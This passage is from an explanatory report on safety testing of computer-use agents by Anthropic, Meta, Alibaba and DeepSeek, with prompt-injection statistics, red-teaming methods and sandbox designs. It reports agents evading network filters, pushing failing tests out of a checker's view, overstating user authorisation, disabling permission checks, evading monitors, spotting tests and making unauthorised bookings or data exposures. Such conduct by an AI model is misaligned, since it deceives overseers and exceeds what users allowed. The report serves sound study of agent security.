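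The safeguards stopped nearly all the browser attacks but did little to protect desktop control. A persistent attacker succeeded in 8 of the 14 desktop scenarios (57.1%) with the safeguards, compared with 7 (50.0%) without them. The difference comes from one scenario in which a single attempt out of 200 succeeded, and Anthropic does not consider it statistically significant.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the same rate with safeguards after 200 attempts, 57.1%, according to VentureBeat. The matching rates give no sign of progress on desktop control between the two models, but there may have been some improvement, since Anthropic may have used a different attacker for Opus 4.6.

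Anthropic tested coding and desktop control with Shade, an automated attack system from the security company Gray Swan that improves its attacks by learning from failed ones. The standard version's attacks failed against the latest Claude models in the coding tests, so Gray Swan trained a stronger version against older models.

Professional red teamers wrote the browser attacks while working against Claude Opus 4.7, which put that model at a disadvantage when Anthropic ran the attacks on several models. The tests used 129 web environments that Anthropic had kept out of the models' training. Without safeguards, 40.0% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.7, compared with 31.5% against Opus 4.8. On desktop control, Opus 4.7 resisted attacks much better than Opus 4.8 did. Single attempts succeeded 0.46% of the time against Opus 4.7 and 7.14% of the time against Opus 4.8.

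An upgrade can therefore make an agent more vulnerable. Anthropic acknowledged this, placing Opus 4.8 between Opus 4.7 and the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 in overall robustness. But Opus 4.8 was less likely to mistake harmless content for an attack, and Anthropic considered this a better balance for coding.

Reasoning before acting also had mixed effects on Opus 4.8's resistance to attacks. Without safeguards, turning reasoning on lowered the attack success rate from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser.

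*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, questions whether safeguards added at deployment make up for a less robust model. Anthropic's figures suggest they can in the browser but not on the desktop.

Anthropic also held a one-week contest with Gray Swan, in which expert red teamers attacked Opus 4.8 and other companies' models without knowing which was which. Opus 4.8 had no extra safeguards, while the other models ran as their developers sell them. Opus 4.8 did better than comparable models from other companies. The 12 scenarios covered tool use, coding and browsing, so the contest provides no evidence about desktop control, where Opus 4.8 had its most worrying results.

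### Models released after Opus 4.8

Anthropic has since reported progress on all three types of work. According to its Opus 5 card, the model's largest safety gains over Opus 4.8 as an agent were in resisting prompt injection, including in computer use. The Decoder cites a more general Gray Swan test in which the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

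Other models improved less evenly. Claude Mythos 5 is the model behind Fable 5, with different safeguards. Anthropic placed it between Opus 4.8 and the earlier Mythos Preview on safety tests for coding and computer use, but it had the best result Anthropic had seen on a Gray Swan prompt injection test. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 resisted prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6 but refused more harmless cybersecurity requests in Claude Code.

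The newest models are Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them, too, as one model with different safeguards. Fable has stronger protections against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so Anthropic offers it to everyone. Those protections are meant to stop dangerous requests from users, and there is little reason to expect them to stop an agent from following a hidden instruction on a hotel's website.

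Their system card was public by 11 November, when the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The card has sections on prompt injection, escapes from sandboxes and the publication of harmful software packages. The rates Anthropic gave for Claude in Chrome in August are for older models, so they don't measure how the extension performs with Fable 5.2.

### Harmful requests

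To test for misuse, Anthropic gave Opus 4.8 112 harmful tasks and tools for controlling a computer in a sandbox. The tasks involved surveillance, harmful content or large-scale abuse, and the model received each one twice, once with reasoning on and once with it off. It refused in 81.7% of the 224 attempts, compared with 89.3% for Opus 4.7 and 93.8% for Mythos Preview.

Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 was more willing to start a task without considering what it might be for. For example, it was more likely to treat collecting public data as a purely technical job. Such requests are hard to judge because a market researcher and a stalker might both ask an agent to gather public posts. Anthropic reported no matching set of harmless tasks for computer use, so it is unclear whether the models that refused more often were better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or just more cautious.

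The same model handled misuse better in coding. In Claude Code, Opus 4.8 refused 95.1% of malicious requests, up from 91.2% for Opus 4.7, and still helped with about 92% of legitimate ones. A developer that tested for misuse only in its coding agent would have concluded that the new model was safer.

Anthropic also measured how much damage the model could do if it didn't refuse. It had a version with reduced safety training use simulated social media tools to run a campaign discouraging people from voting. This version met 73.3% of the criteria for a successful campaign, up from 57.1% for Opus 4.7, mainly because it recovered better when the simulated platform suspended its accounts. The ordinary version refused essentially from the start. Refusals therefore matter more as the models improve, because a harmful request that the model fails to refuse can do more damage.

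For a later model, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that refusals of malicious computer-use requests were about as frequent as for other recent Claude models.

### Overreach

Anthropic's best evidence on overreach comes from monitoring its own staff's use of the models. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, Opus 4.8 tried to get around a network filter that blocked certain websites, and it sometimes succeeded. In one case it wrote in its reasoning that "this is getting into evasion territory" but went ahead on the grounds that the data was public and the task legitimate.

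In another case, an automated checker kept prompting Opus 4.8 to continue because some software tests were failing. The model decided the checker was wrong. It found that the checker could read only the most recent 400 kilobytes of the session, so it produced a large amount of clean output to push the failures out of view. A user who relies on a similar check to confirm that an agent has finished its work could be misled in the same way.

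These cases involved code and network access, not clicking through a desktop. Some early testers reported that the model deleted files when the task only arguably required it, a problem closer to everyday office work.

Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 got around restrictions less often than Opus 4.7 or Mythos Preview, except for limits on network requests, which it got around about as often. Anthropic acknowledges that its staff had used Opus 4.8 less than Mythos Preview before release, so they had fewer chances to see the worst behaviour.

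Anthropic also ran 2,600 simulated sessions in which another model tried to provoke bad behaviour. Some took place on a real but isolated Linux desktop, which makes them more relevant to computer-use agents than text-based tests. Opus 4.8 took far fewer misaligned actions on its own initiative than Opus 4.7. But it could usually tell tests from real work. It consistently rated records of real use as more realistic than the tests, except for one narrow group of tests in sandboxes. When Anthropic suppressed its awareness of being tested, the model's behaviour changed only moderately.

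The problem continued in later models. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the system card for those models, describes Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers and broken permission checks to finish tasks. Sometimes it overstated what the user had authorised. In fewer than 0.01% of cases, it started other agents with their permission checks turned off. Misreporting the user's request could undermine one of the main defences in Anthropic's products, a classifier that compares the agent's actions with that request.

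### Claude's role in testing Claude

Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to help build and run the tests of Opus 4.6. According to the February 2026 system card, staff working under time pressure had the model fix problems in the evaluation software and analyse results. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such access to influence measurements of its own abilities.

Anthropic did not think this had been a significant risk, because it had seen no evidence that Opus 4.6 had dangerous goals. This reasoning is partly circular, since some of the evidence about the model's goals comes from tests it might have affected. Still, nothing suggests that Opus 4.6 tampered with its results, and attacks by outside red teamers are a check that doesn't depend entirely on Anthropic's software.

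In a separate test, Opus 4.6 with reasoning on completed a suspicious side task without alerting an automated monitor 18% of the time. Anthropic argued that a model with hidden goals would therefore very probably be caught, but noted that the rate was higher than for other recent models.

For the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic had Mythos Preview compare a draft of the alignment section with the company's internal discussions. The review found no false statements, but it showed that no test looked specifically for a model that behaves well in order to influence its own training. Anthropic agreed that it would ideally have better measurements of this behavior. The review was useful, but it came from a closely related model and does not replace an outside audit.

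### Cowork and desktop control

Anthropic has reported less testing of Cowork than of Claude in Chrome. It published prompt injection results for Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface on 5 February 2026, so customers could read about the risk more than six weeks before they could turn on Cowork's desktop control. Even with safeguards, the model did poorly against an attacker with many tries. The test did not cover Cowork's desktop control as customers would use it.

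Anthropic reported the results from Cowork's own harness with the August announcement, seven months after Cowork's preview began. No attack from the original test succeeded in that harness. It is unclear whether Anthropic ran a similar test on Cowork before the preview. The alignment tests in the Opus 4.8 card are not a substitute, because Anthropic says they focus on the model and do not cover changes in behaviour caused by products such as Cowork.

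Anthropic has said that the whole Cowork agent at first ran in a virtual machine. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic chose this stronger barrier because Cowork's users are less likely than programmers to recognise a dangerous command.

Later versions run less of the agent inside the virtual machine. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, code still runs there, but the part of the agent that manages the conversation, reads and changes files, and fetches web pages runs directly on the user's computer. Permission rules in the app limit which folders that part can use. These rules can work well, but a flaw in them exposes more than it would if the whole agent ran in a virtual machine.

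Desktop control has no such barrier. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork* quotes Anthropic's warning that Claude is then working with "your actual desktop and apps, rather than an isolated sandbox". Claude has to work outside the virtual machine because the user's own applications are not inside it. Anthropic justifies sandboxes by arguing that nobody can steal credentials that never enter them, but on a desktop the user's mail and other accounts may already be open.

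Desktop control therefore combines the weakest containment with the type of work where safeguards helped Opus 4.8 least. Users can reduce the risk by closing sensitive applications and watching what Claude does. When Cowork launched, Willison objected that it was unfair to tell people who don't program to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate prompt injection. Within days, according to VentureBeat, outside researchers had found a way to steal files through Cowork.

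## What Meta has reported about Muse

Muse runs mainly on a computer in Meta's cloud, so it initially has less direct access to the user's files than Anthropic's desktop control does. Meta described this design in detail on 8 September 2026, the day it released Muse in the United States. Meta has said less about how well the design resists attacks. Most of what is known about Muse's failures comes from journalists, outside researchers and posts by Meta employees.

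### How Muse is built

On launch day, Meta published *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), by Tarek Sheasha, a vice president at Meta Superintelligence Labs. According to Sheasha, Meta trained the model to be aware of prompt injection but still expected it to make mistakes and come under attack, so the company designed the rest of the system to limit the damage.

Meta gives each user a virtual machine with its own browser and storage, and divides the machine into two areas. The harness, the user's working files and any programs Muse runs are in a closed-off area called the cell, where Muse also handles material from strangers, such as a hotel's web page. Security services and the user's more sensitive data are outside the cell, and the harness never receives real passwords or access keys. A program that gains full administrator rights inside the cell still has only ordinary rights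 outside it.

Separate safety models and classifiers, also outside the cell, check the main model's inputs and outputs for prompt injections and other threats. A gatekeeper called Sentinel controls every interaction with the internet and connected services. Muse can suggest an action, but Sentinel decides whether to allow it, block it or ask the user, according to Axios.

Suppose Muse is booking the Lisbon hotel, and the hotel's page contains a hidden instruction to send the user's email password to a stranger. Even if the model follows the instruction, Muse has no password to send. It can't switch Sentinel off, and other users' data is on other virtual machines. The main advantage of these protections over training is that they don't depend on the model detecting the attack.

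The design protects less against an attack that uses access the user has granted. A hijacked Muse that can send email can forward the user's confidential emails without needing the mailbox password. Sentinel then has to detect that the user wouldn't want that message sent. If it refers the decision to the user, the protection depends on the user reading the request carefully.

Some harmful actions, such as making a booking for the wrong date, may not look suspicious to Sentinel. An attacker might also only want Muse to give the user false information, for instance that a rival hotel is full. Chen and colleagues found it much easier to make Claude Sonnet 5 give false information than to make it change something in an application.

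Muse can also write its own connectors, the links through which it uses other services. Meta built the original connectors with the companies that run those services. Those companies may not have looked at the connectors Muse writes, but traffic through these connectors still has to pass through Sentinel.

Meta receives some data from the virtual machine, which it needs to run the model and monitor the service. By default, Meta can use what people ask its models, though users can turn this off. At launch, Meta was working on a confidential version in which it could not see inside the user's virtual machine, and aimed to release it by the end of 2026.

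### Testing before the launch

Meta's employees had been using Muse since early 2026. Sheasha admits that giving it access to their inboxes and letting it run unattended "didn't always work out as planned". Meta also red-teamed Muse as an agent and ran a private bug bounty, a programme that pays security researchers for reporting flaws. It opened the bounty to everyone on launch day.

Sheasha's summary of this work doesn't include an attack success rate, the number of attempts, or the name of any outside evaluator. It is unclear whether Meta has published such figures elsewhere. Outsiders took part in the bounty, but a bounty produces a list of flaws without a failure rate, because nobody counts the unsuccessful attacks. Without that rate, readers can't tell whether Sentinel stops nearly all harmful actions or only half of them.

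Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, told Reuters that the company had delayed a release in April to make Muse more secure. He said the extra work had allowed Meta to "hit the minimum bar we needed to", but Reuters did not explain what that bar was.

Meta was still working on Muse's security in the last days before launch. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) describes internal posts and documents about flaws that could have let someone break out of Muse's virtual machine. According to a source at Meta, at least one flaw could have given an ordinary Muse user access to sensitive company databases. In general, such an escape can also expose other users' virtual machines.

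Several of the flaws were in the Linux virtualisation software that Meta uses for Muse, and at least one was related to a flaw that became known in July. On 27 August, less than two weeks before the launch, Meta's engineers began a concentrated effort to strengthen the system. They reduced what Muse could reach on Meta's systems and restricted the network addresses it could connect to. The effort lasted a "handful of weeks and weekends", according to an internal post, so some of it probably continued after the launch.

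Finding the flaws before release counts in favour of Meta's testing, and Koebler notes that such a push is not necessarily unusual for a major product. But the source described "half-baked protections being rushed out to enable the launch". This is one anonymous employee's judgement, but it is a more serious criticism than the flaws themselves. Meta told Koebler it was proud of its work to make Muse safe, secure and private.

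### What employees were reporting in launch week

Katie Paul of Reuters reported on launch day, 8 September, that Meta employees were still describing serious security problems that week in internal posts Paul had seen. In one case, someone asked Muse to identify toys in pictures from a child's birthday party, and it got around its guardrails and exposed a person's private iCloud photos.

Other posts were about reliability. One employee asked Muse to watch for tickets and other items that sell out quickly, but it stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes, silently ignored some errors, and sometimes turned off the monitoring for no apparent reason. Some feedback was positive, including from an employee who found Muse so useful on a honeymoon in Indonesia that it became "the third participant".

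Meta did not respond to Reuters about the specific incidents. Shah said more generally that nobody could promise there would never be a mistake, but that Meta had designed every part of the system to be as safe, secure and private as possible.

The iCloud case looks like overreach, since the request was harmless and there is no sign of an attacker. Employee testing is good at finding this kind of problem because employees use real accounts and ask for things a test designer might not think of. But a report in launch week leaves little time to find the cause, and it is unclear whether Meta fixed this problem before releasing Muse.

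### Reports on the underlying models

Meta has also published safety reports on its models. In a post on how it tests advanced AI, Meta promised that these reports would include its test results, its reasons for releasing a model and the limitations it had yet to address. The reports mostly cover three severe risks: help with chemical or biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and loss of human control over an AI system.

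Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* covers the first Muse model, from April 2026. Meta reported low rates of deception and found Muse Spark less willing to help with cyberattacks than comparable models. It also reported that the model was very good at refusing dangerous requests in chemistry and biology. These refusals mainly concern the model's answers rather than its actions.

Meta reported that Muse Spark was susceptible both to prompt injection in agentic settings, where a model uses tools and takes actions, and to jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules) that adapt to its defences. It said many similar models had the same problem. Meta released Muse Spark to run its chatbot, Meta AI, where a successful injection would usually do less harm than in an agent with access to someone's mailbox.

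Meta also used PropensityBench, a test developed by a collaboration led by the University of Maryland, to examine how Muse Spark behaves under simulated operational pressure (UMIACS, *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New Multimodal AI Model*, 2026). This test is closer to the problem of overreach, because an agent under pressure to finish has more reason to take a forbidden shortcut.

Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a version of Muse Spark that coordinates several agents on hard problems. Meta placed this version at the same risk thresholds as Muse Spark. That comparison applies to the three severe risks, so it doesn't show whether several agents working together are easier to hijack than one.

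Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, on the next version, covers actions in more detail, with a section of red-team results on direct misuse and prompt injection in agentic settings. These tests were of the model, however, and Muse adds safety models and Sentinel, which could make the product considerably harder to attack.

Muse probably launched on a later version than Muse Spark 1.1. Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September, six days before Muse, and Wang said its improvements would be useful for personal agents, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). It is unclear whether Meta published a separate safety report for 1.3. If it didn't, the 1.1 results are the nearest published evidence, but they may not hold for 1.3. The comparison of Claude Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 showed that a newer model can be easier to hijack than its predecessor.

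In August, a month before the launch, Meta reported unexpected autonomous behaviour by one of its models during cybersecurity testing, according to *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026). A hacking exercise is very different from booking a hotel, but both require an agent to stay within the limits of its task.

### Muse Wonder

Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full followed in October. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that their model card covers the same three severe risks. Meta could not rule out that, without safeguards, the models would reach its high-risk threshold for chemical and biological misuse. With safeguards, it rated the remaining risk as moderate or lower in all three areas.

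The card's most practical advice on agents is that a person should confirm any irreversible action. Meta also designed the models to check with users before important steps and trained them not to share private information without permission. OpenAI gives a measured rate for confirmations, but these statements from Meta describe only intended behaviour.

Meta also trained the models to persist through difficulties by recovering from errors and trying other approaches. It measures this persistence with a test called FocusBench. Persistence would have helped the employee whose ticket monitoring kept stopping. But it could also make overreach more likely, because an agent that is good at finding workarounds may find one its user never allowed, such as paying with the company card. A high persistence score is therefore reassuring only alongside a test in which some workarounds are forbidden.

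At the release, Meta called Muse Wonder its "most aligned model to date" and promised a full report with more safety evaluations "soon". It is unclear whether Meta has since published that report, but people who started using the models in October did not have it.

### Security flaws found after the launch

Outside researchers began reporting security flaws within two weeks. *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026) reports that the security researcher Patrick Wardle disclosed one in Muse's Mac app on 21 September. Malicious software already running on the Mac could change an undocumented setting, redirect the app's transcription traffic and capture the digital key that controls the agent. Wardle used a hijacked session to get the location of a linked iPhone and start a Bluetooth scan on it. Meta removed the setting within a day.

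This attack could work without fooling the model, so even a perfect score on a prompt injection test would not have ruled it out. An ordinary security review of the Mac app could have found the setting before release.

Another flaw could have given an attacker access to a user's virtual machine and the sensitive information in it. An outside researcher found it through the bug bounty, and Meta decided to add a clearer safety warning to Muse, according to Reuters' *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026), which cites The Information. A warning may lead users to connect fewer accounts, but it doesn't make the virtual machine more secure.

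In October, *Meta's Muse AI Agent Caught Leaking Users' Intimate Personal Information* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that Muse was exposing sensitive chat logs to the public and that finding them took no hacking skill. Testers can check for this kind of exposure before release by seeing what a stranger without an account can open.

The next case was closer to the threat that Meta had designed the cell to contain. On 24 November, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* that researchers had found a chain of flaws that could let a single malicious web page expose a user's private chats. Pre-release red teaming might have found the chain, but chains are hard to find because each flaw can seem minor by itself. By then, Meta had been offering rewards for such discoveries for months, and presumably many more people were looking than before the launch.

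### Private messages and invented bank balances

*As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026), published on 18 November, gives the fullest account of Muse's behaviour in everyday use. Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described unwanted actions by Muse since its launch.

Muse reminded one employee to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, though she had not knowingly given Muse access to the app. Reuters worked with people from Signal and from the AI Now Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, to test whether Muse could read Signal messages. When asked, Muse could read them on an Android phone and a Mac but not on an iPhone (Constantin, 2026, *An extreme privacy violation*).

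On Android, Muse read Signal messages from notifications. On the Mac, it read them using screenshots and the accessibility tools that Apple provides for people with disabilities. It did not break Signal's encryption, which protects messages on their way between devices. In both cases, Muse bypassed Meta's own connector system and used general permissions from the initial setup.

Meta's main safety argument relies on running Muse in a virtual machine in the cloud, but that can't isolate Muse from a phone or laptop it has permission to read. Once Muse can see a Mac's screen, it can see whatever the user has open, which makes it more like Claude's desktop control.

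Meta replied that Muse can access other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. According to Ma (2026), in *This seems like an extreme privacy violation*, a spokesperson said that Android users must opt in to notification access and that the Mac requires several confirmations. But another employee had found that Muse had access to Android notifications by default. Meta also says its employees use different versions from the public, which may explain part of this disagreement. Users who clicked "allow" may still not have understood that this included private messages from an app they never connected.

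A tester could have caught the problem fairly easily before release by leaving Signal unconnected, completing the normal setup and asking Muse to read a Signal message. Reuters and its partners did roughly this.

Another post described a chat about fishing weather in which Muse also gave an employee two bank balances, $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab. The employee had never discussed banking with Muse and feared that the figures belonged to someone else. Others received messages about childcare requests they hadn't made and orders they hadn't placed.

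A member of Meta's AI team told colleagues that built-in prompts push Muse to start conversations between sessions, and that it seemed to be making things up in response. Ma describes the messages as confirmed hallucinations, but Reuters could not establish whether Muse had invented the information or taken it from other accounts. Meta's explanation is plausible. An invented balance is confusing, but showing a real one from another account would be a serious data breach.

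Testers could tell the two apart by filling trial accounts with unique made-up details and checking whether any appear in another account. They would also have to leave Muse running between conversations, because a test that ends when the task is finished would miss messages Muse sends later on its own.

One employee also said that Muse booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. Sentinel should at least ask the user before an action like this. Testers could look for such failures before release by repeatedly asking the agent for hotel suggestions and counting how often it pays for a booking.

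Meta called the examples "isolated incidents" and said it had already addressed many of the apparent mix-ups between accounts. Two dozen posts don't show how common the problems are, because Reuters had no count of how often employees used Muse without trouble. But the app had more than 10 million downloads by then, so even a rare failure could affect many people. Meta warns new users that Muse may make mistakes, and its terms of service make them responsible for what the agent does.

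Muse can affect people who have not accepted those terms. *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) points out that Muse can build up a memory of a user's friends, family and contacts. Testing only whether Muse respects its user's wishes would not measure this risk.

### Manus

Manus is no longer a Meta product. Its sparse entry in the AI Agent Index dates from the end of 2025, when Meta was buying the company, so it provides almost no evidence of how much safety testing took place under Meta's ownership. It is unclear whether Meta or Manus published any safety results while Meta owned the company.

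## What Alibaba and DeepSeek have reported

Alibaba has published a measured result from an August 2026 prompt injection test of a computer-use agent. DeepSeek has published safety tests of a model and security advice for users of its Harness software, but no test results accompany the advice. Both companies release much of their work as weights and software for other developers to build on, so some of the testing that OpenAI or Anthropic would do before a launch is left to others.

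### Alibaba's prompt injection test

*Qwen-CUA* (Lu, Bai et al., 2026) describes a model that Alibaba's Qwen team and the research group XLang Lab trained to operate computers. The model receives only screenshots and responds with mouse and keyboard actions. Its weights are public, along with code for a demonstration browser agent. Like GUI-Owl, it therefore counts as an open-weight release rather than a product.

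The researchers tested Qwen-CUA on RedTeamCUA, a public benchmark from 2025. The agent gets a harmless task while text planted in a file-sharing service (ownCloud), a workplace chat program (Rocket.Chat) or Reddit tries to redirect it. The first four columns of figures are attack success rates, so lower is better:

| Model | ownCloud | Rocket.Chat | Reddit | All attacks | Harmless tasks completed |
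|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-CUA | 27.1% | 7.6% | 14.6% | 16.4% | 74.0% |
| Qwen3.7 | 50.3% | 24.7% | 34.7% | 36.6% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 37.2% | 4.2% | 5.6% | 15.6% | 75.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 80.7% |

Attacks succeeded less than half as often against Qwen-CUA as against Qwen3.7, Alibaba's general-purpose model. The success rate against Qwen-CUA was about the same as against GPT-5.5 and more than 20 times the rate against Opus 4.8.

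The Rocket.Chat figure may overstate Qwen-CUA's safety, because the agent completed only 32.6% of the harmless tasks there. Lu and colleagues note that an agent that gets stuck may fail to carry out the attacker's instructions too. On ownCloud, where the agent completed nearly 95% of its tasks, more than a quarter of the attacks succeeded.

Some of the improvement over Qwen3.7 may come from reasoning. Qwen-CUA reasons before it acts, but the researchers switched off Qwen3.7's reasoning in the tests they ran themselves. They did not report a run of Qwen3.7 with reasoning on, which would have separated the effect of reasoning from that of the new training.

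The attacks are also fairly easy to resist by current standards. In Anthropic's desktop test, an attacker that learned from its failures succeeded in 7.14% of attempts against Opus 4.8 without safeguards, about ten times the rate in RedTeamCUA. The two tests differ in other ways, but a skilled attacker would probably succeed against Qwen-CUA more than 16.4% of the time. The paper gives no rate for repeated attempts. It describes the result as improved resistance, "not a deployment-safety guarantee".

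Alibaba also trained a larger version, Qwen-CUA-Max, with over a trillion parameters. It completes more desktop tasks than Qwen-CUA, but the paper reports no attack success rate for it.

### Misuse, overreach and confirmations

Of the four kinds of harm, the paper directly tests only prompt injection. Seven of its eight benchmarks measure whether the agent can do a job. The eighth, RedTeamCUA, tests prompt injection but uses harmless user requests, so it doesn't measure misuse. The researchers cite OS-Harm, which includes deliberately harmful requests, but report no score on it.

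Their closest evidence on overreach comes from OSWorld-Verified, a test of everyday desktop work. It includes 32 impossible tasks, and Qwen-CUA correctly recognised that the task was impossible and stopped in 28 of them. This matters because an agent that won't accept failure has more reason to look for a forbidden workaround. But the test doesn't offer the agent a colleague's password or a saved company card, so it can't show whether the agent would use one.

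The training method could encourage shortcuts. A program checked the state of the computer at the end of each task and rewarded the agent for the result, regardless of how the agent achieved it. Such a program penalises unauthorised steps only if it was written to check for them.

Lu and colleagues also trained the agent to ask questions. In some tasks, a simulated user had information the agent needed and revealed it only when asked. The training rewarded asking only if it led to the right outcome. This should teach an agent booking the Lisbon trip to ask which hotel the user prefers. It gives the agent much less reason to ask whether it may pay, because the final booking can look the same with or without permission.

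The researchers built confirmations into an internal Chrome extension so that the agent asks the user for permission. In their published example, a user asks for the cheapest cloud server. The agent proposes a purchase plan and waits for approval, asks again before it changes the server's configuration, and pauses before a risky expansion of the disk. These are sensible places to stop, but this is one example, whereas OpenAI tested Operator's confirmations on 607 tasks and published the rate.

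### Alibaba's other models and the Qwen app

Alibaba has disclosed less about its other releases. The AI Agent Index found no system card for Mobile-Agent, the research project behind GUI-Owl. Alibaba's 2025 report on GUI-Owl gives scores for completing tasks on phones and desktops. It is unclear whether the company also tested GUI-Owl on harmful requests or prompt injection.

Alibaba trained Qwen3.8-Max, a general-purpose model from the summer of 2026, partly to work as an agent. When the newsletter article *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* came out, Alibaba had published neither a technical report nor a model card for it, though it may have done so since. Customers could already use the model through QwenWork, a service offered as a free public beta in China and by subscription in the United States. The name suggests an agent for office work, but whether it operates a screen is uncertain.

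The same uncertainty applies to safety results for Qwen4-Max, the flagship model from November 2026, and for payments in the Qwen app. For the app, the useful figures would be how often it asks before paying and how often it orders the wrong thing. Qwen-CUA's results don't show either, because the app connects directly to Alibaba's services.

### DeepSeek's tests of its models

DeepSeek included a safety evaluation in its September 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, a reasoning model. It ran R1 on public tests for harmful and biased answers and on attempts to get the model to break its rules. DeepSeek judged the model itself to be moderately safe, about as safe as GPT-4o. DeepSeek's hosted service did better because a separate system also screens conversations for risky content. People who download the weights don't get that system, and DeepSeek warns that further training can weaken the model's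 own protections.

All of this concerns what R1 writes, not how it would act as an agent.

DeepSeek previewed its V4 models in April 2026 and opened an updated V4-Flash to developers in August. According to eWeek's *DeepSeek Opens V4-Flash API Public Beta With Major AI Agent Upgrade* (2026), the update made the model much better at multi-step tasks with external tools. eWeek names six coding and agent benchmarks that DeepSeek used to show this but mentions no safety test. A news article could easily leave one out, so DeepSeek may still have published one.

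The update kept the model's architecture and size and changed only its later training, but V4-Flash could still respond to prompt injection quite differently from the preview. R1 is from an older generation, so its results are very little evidence of how V4-Flash would respond.

### Harness and its safety advice

DeepSeek released Harness ten days after eWeek's report on V4-Flash. DeepSeek's *Safe Use Policy* for the software acknowledges the risk of prompt injection plainly. It warns that the agent may sometimes execute commands embedded in content, even when they conflict with the task. The policy advises users to:

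- run Harness in a virtual machine or container with limited privileges;
- keep confidential information away from the agent;
- require human approval for anything that could cause significant changes;
- install only plugins that come from trusted sources and that someone has reviewed.

This is good advice, but it doesn't show how well Harness protects users who don't follow it. Neither the policy nor DeepSeek's product page for Harness includes an attack success rate, the number of red-teaming attempts or the name of an outside tester. DeepSeek does provide an address for reporting security flaws privately.

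The advice about plugins is hard to follow. Most active users have built or installed at least one plugin, and few are likely to have reviewed the code themselves. The two plugins that give Harness control of a desktop or a logged-in browser deserve particular care, since an error in either could affect the user's accounts.

Harness's default permissions also leave a gap. According to a setup guide by Verdent, which makes AI coding software, the default mode prevents the agent from changing files outside a working folder the user chooses. The mode does not limit which files the agent can read or which network addresses it can contact. In principle, a hidden instruction could therefore make the agent read a password file elsewhere on the computer and send it to a stranger. Anthropic's staff demonstrated almost exactly this with Claude Code. Running the agent in a virtual machine without the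 user's credentials would prevent it, but users have to set that up themselves.

Harness records everything the model sees and every tool it uses in an append-only log. A user can replay the log to find out which web page misled the agent, but that may be too late to prevent harm such as the loss of a password file.

Because sandboxes are plugins too, users can replace the component meant to contain the agent. DeepSeek could test the configuration it ships and usefully publish the result, but that result would not apply to users who replace the sandbox and add desktop control.

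### What Chinese rules require before launch

Under interim measures in force since August 2023, China requires generative AI services that could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment before they open to the public. In practice, this includes the main chatbots. A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks to test for, including political content, discrimination and violations of privacy. The company, or an evaluator it hires, asks the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The company must also show that the model refuses questions it should refuse without refusing too many others.

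The company submits the assessment to the authorities. The regulator publishes lists of the services it has registered, but not their test results.

This assessment covers generated content, not an agent's actions. It applies only to services offered to the public, so publishing weights for others to run probably does not require it.

On 8 May 2026, three Chinese government bodies led by the Cyberspace Administration of China issued "implementation opinions" on agents. In a question-and-answer document published the same day, *《智能体规范应用与创新发展实施意见》答记者问* (2026), the Cyberspace Administration gave phone assistants and cloud-based agents as examples of the products covered, so computer-use agents are clearly in scope.

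Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* provides a full translation of the opinions, which call for a distinction between decisions that only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make alone. Agents must not exceed what the user has authorised. An agent that paid for the flight with a saved company card would break this rule.

The opinions are much less definite about testing. They tell officials to study methods for testing agents' security and to "explore the establishment of an agent security evaluation system". In May 2026, then, the government still had no standard test for agents comparable to the one for chatbots.

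The opinions also divide agents by where they work. In sensitive sectors, regulators can require registration, testing and product recalls. For everyday entertainment and office work, the opinions rely on companies to assess themselves, report information and follow industry rules. An agent that books a business trip would probably fall into this lighter category, even though it handles payments and private email. Geopolitechs describes the approach as deploying first and governing along the way.

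On 1 July, China's national committee for information security standards issued more specific security guidelines for agents. According to MLex's *China issues new guidelines on deployment, use of AI agents* (2026), agents should undergo a security assessment before use. Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines* says the guidelines are for organisations that deploy or use agents. A company that installs Harness would therefore have to assess it, whether or not DeepSeek had done so. An individual who installs it at home would seem to be outside the guidelines.

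### Voluntary commitments

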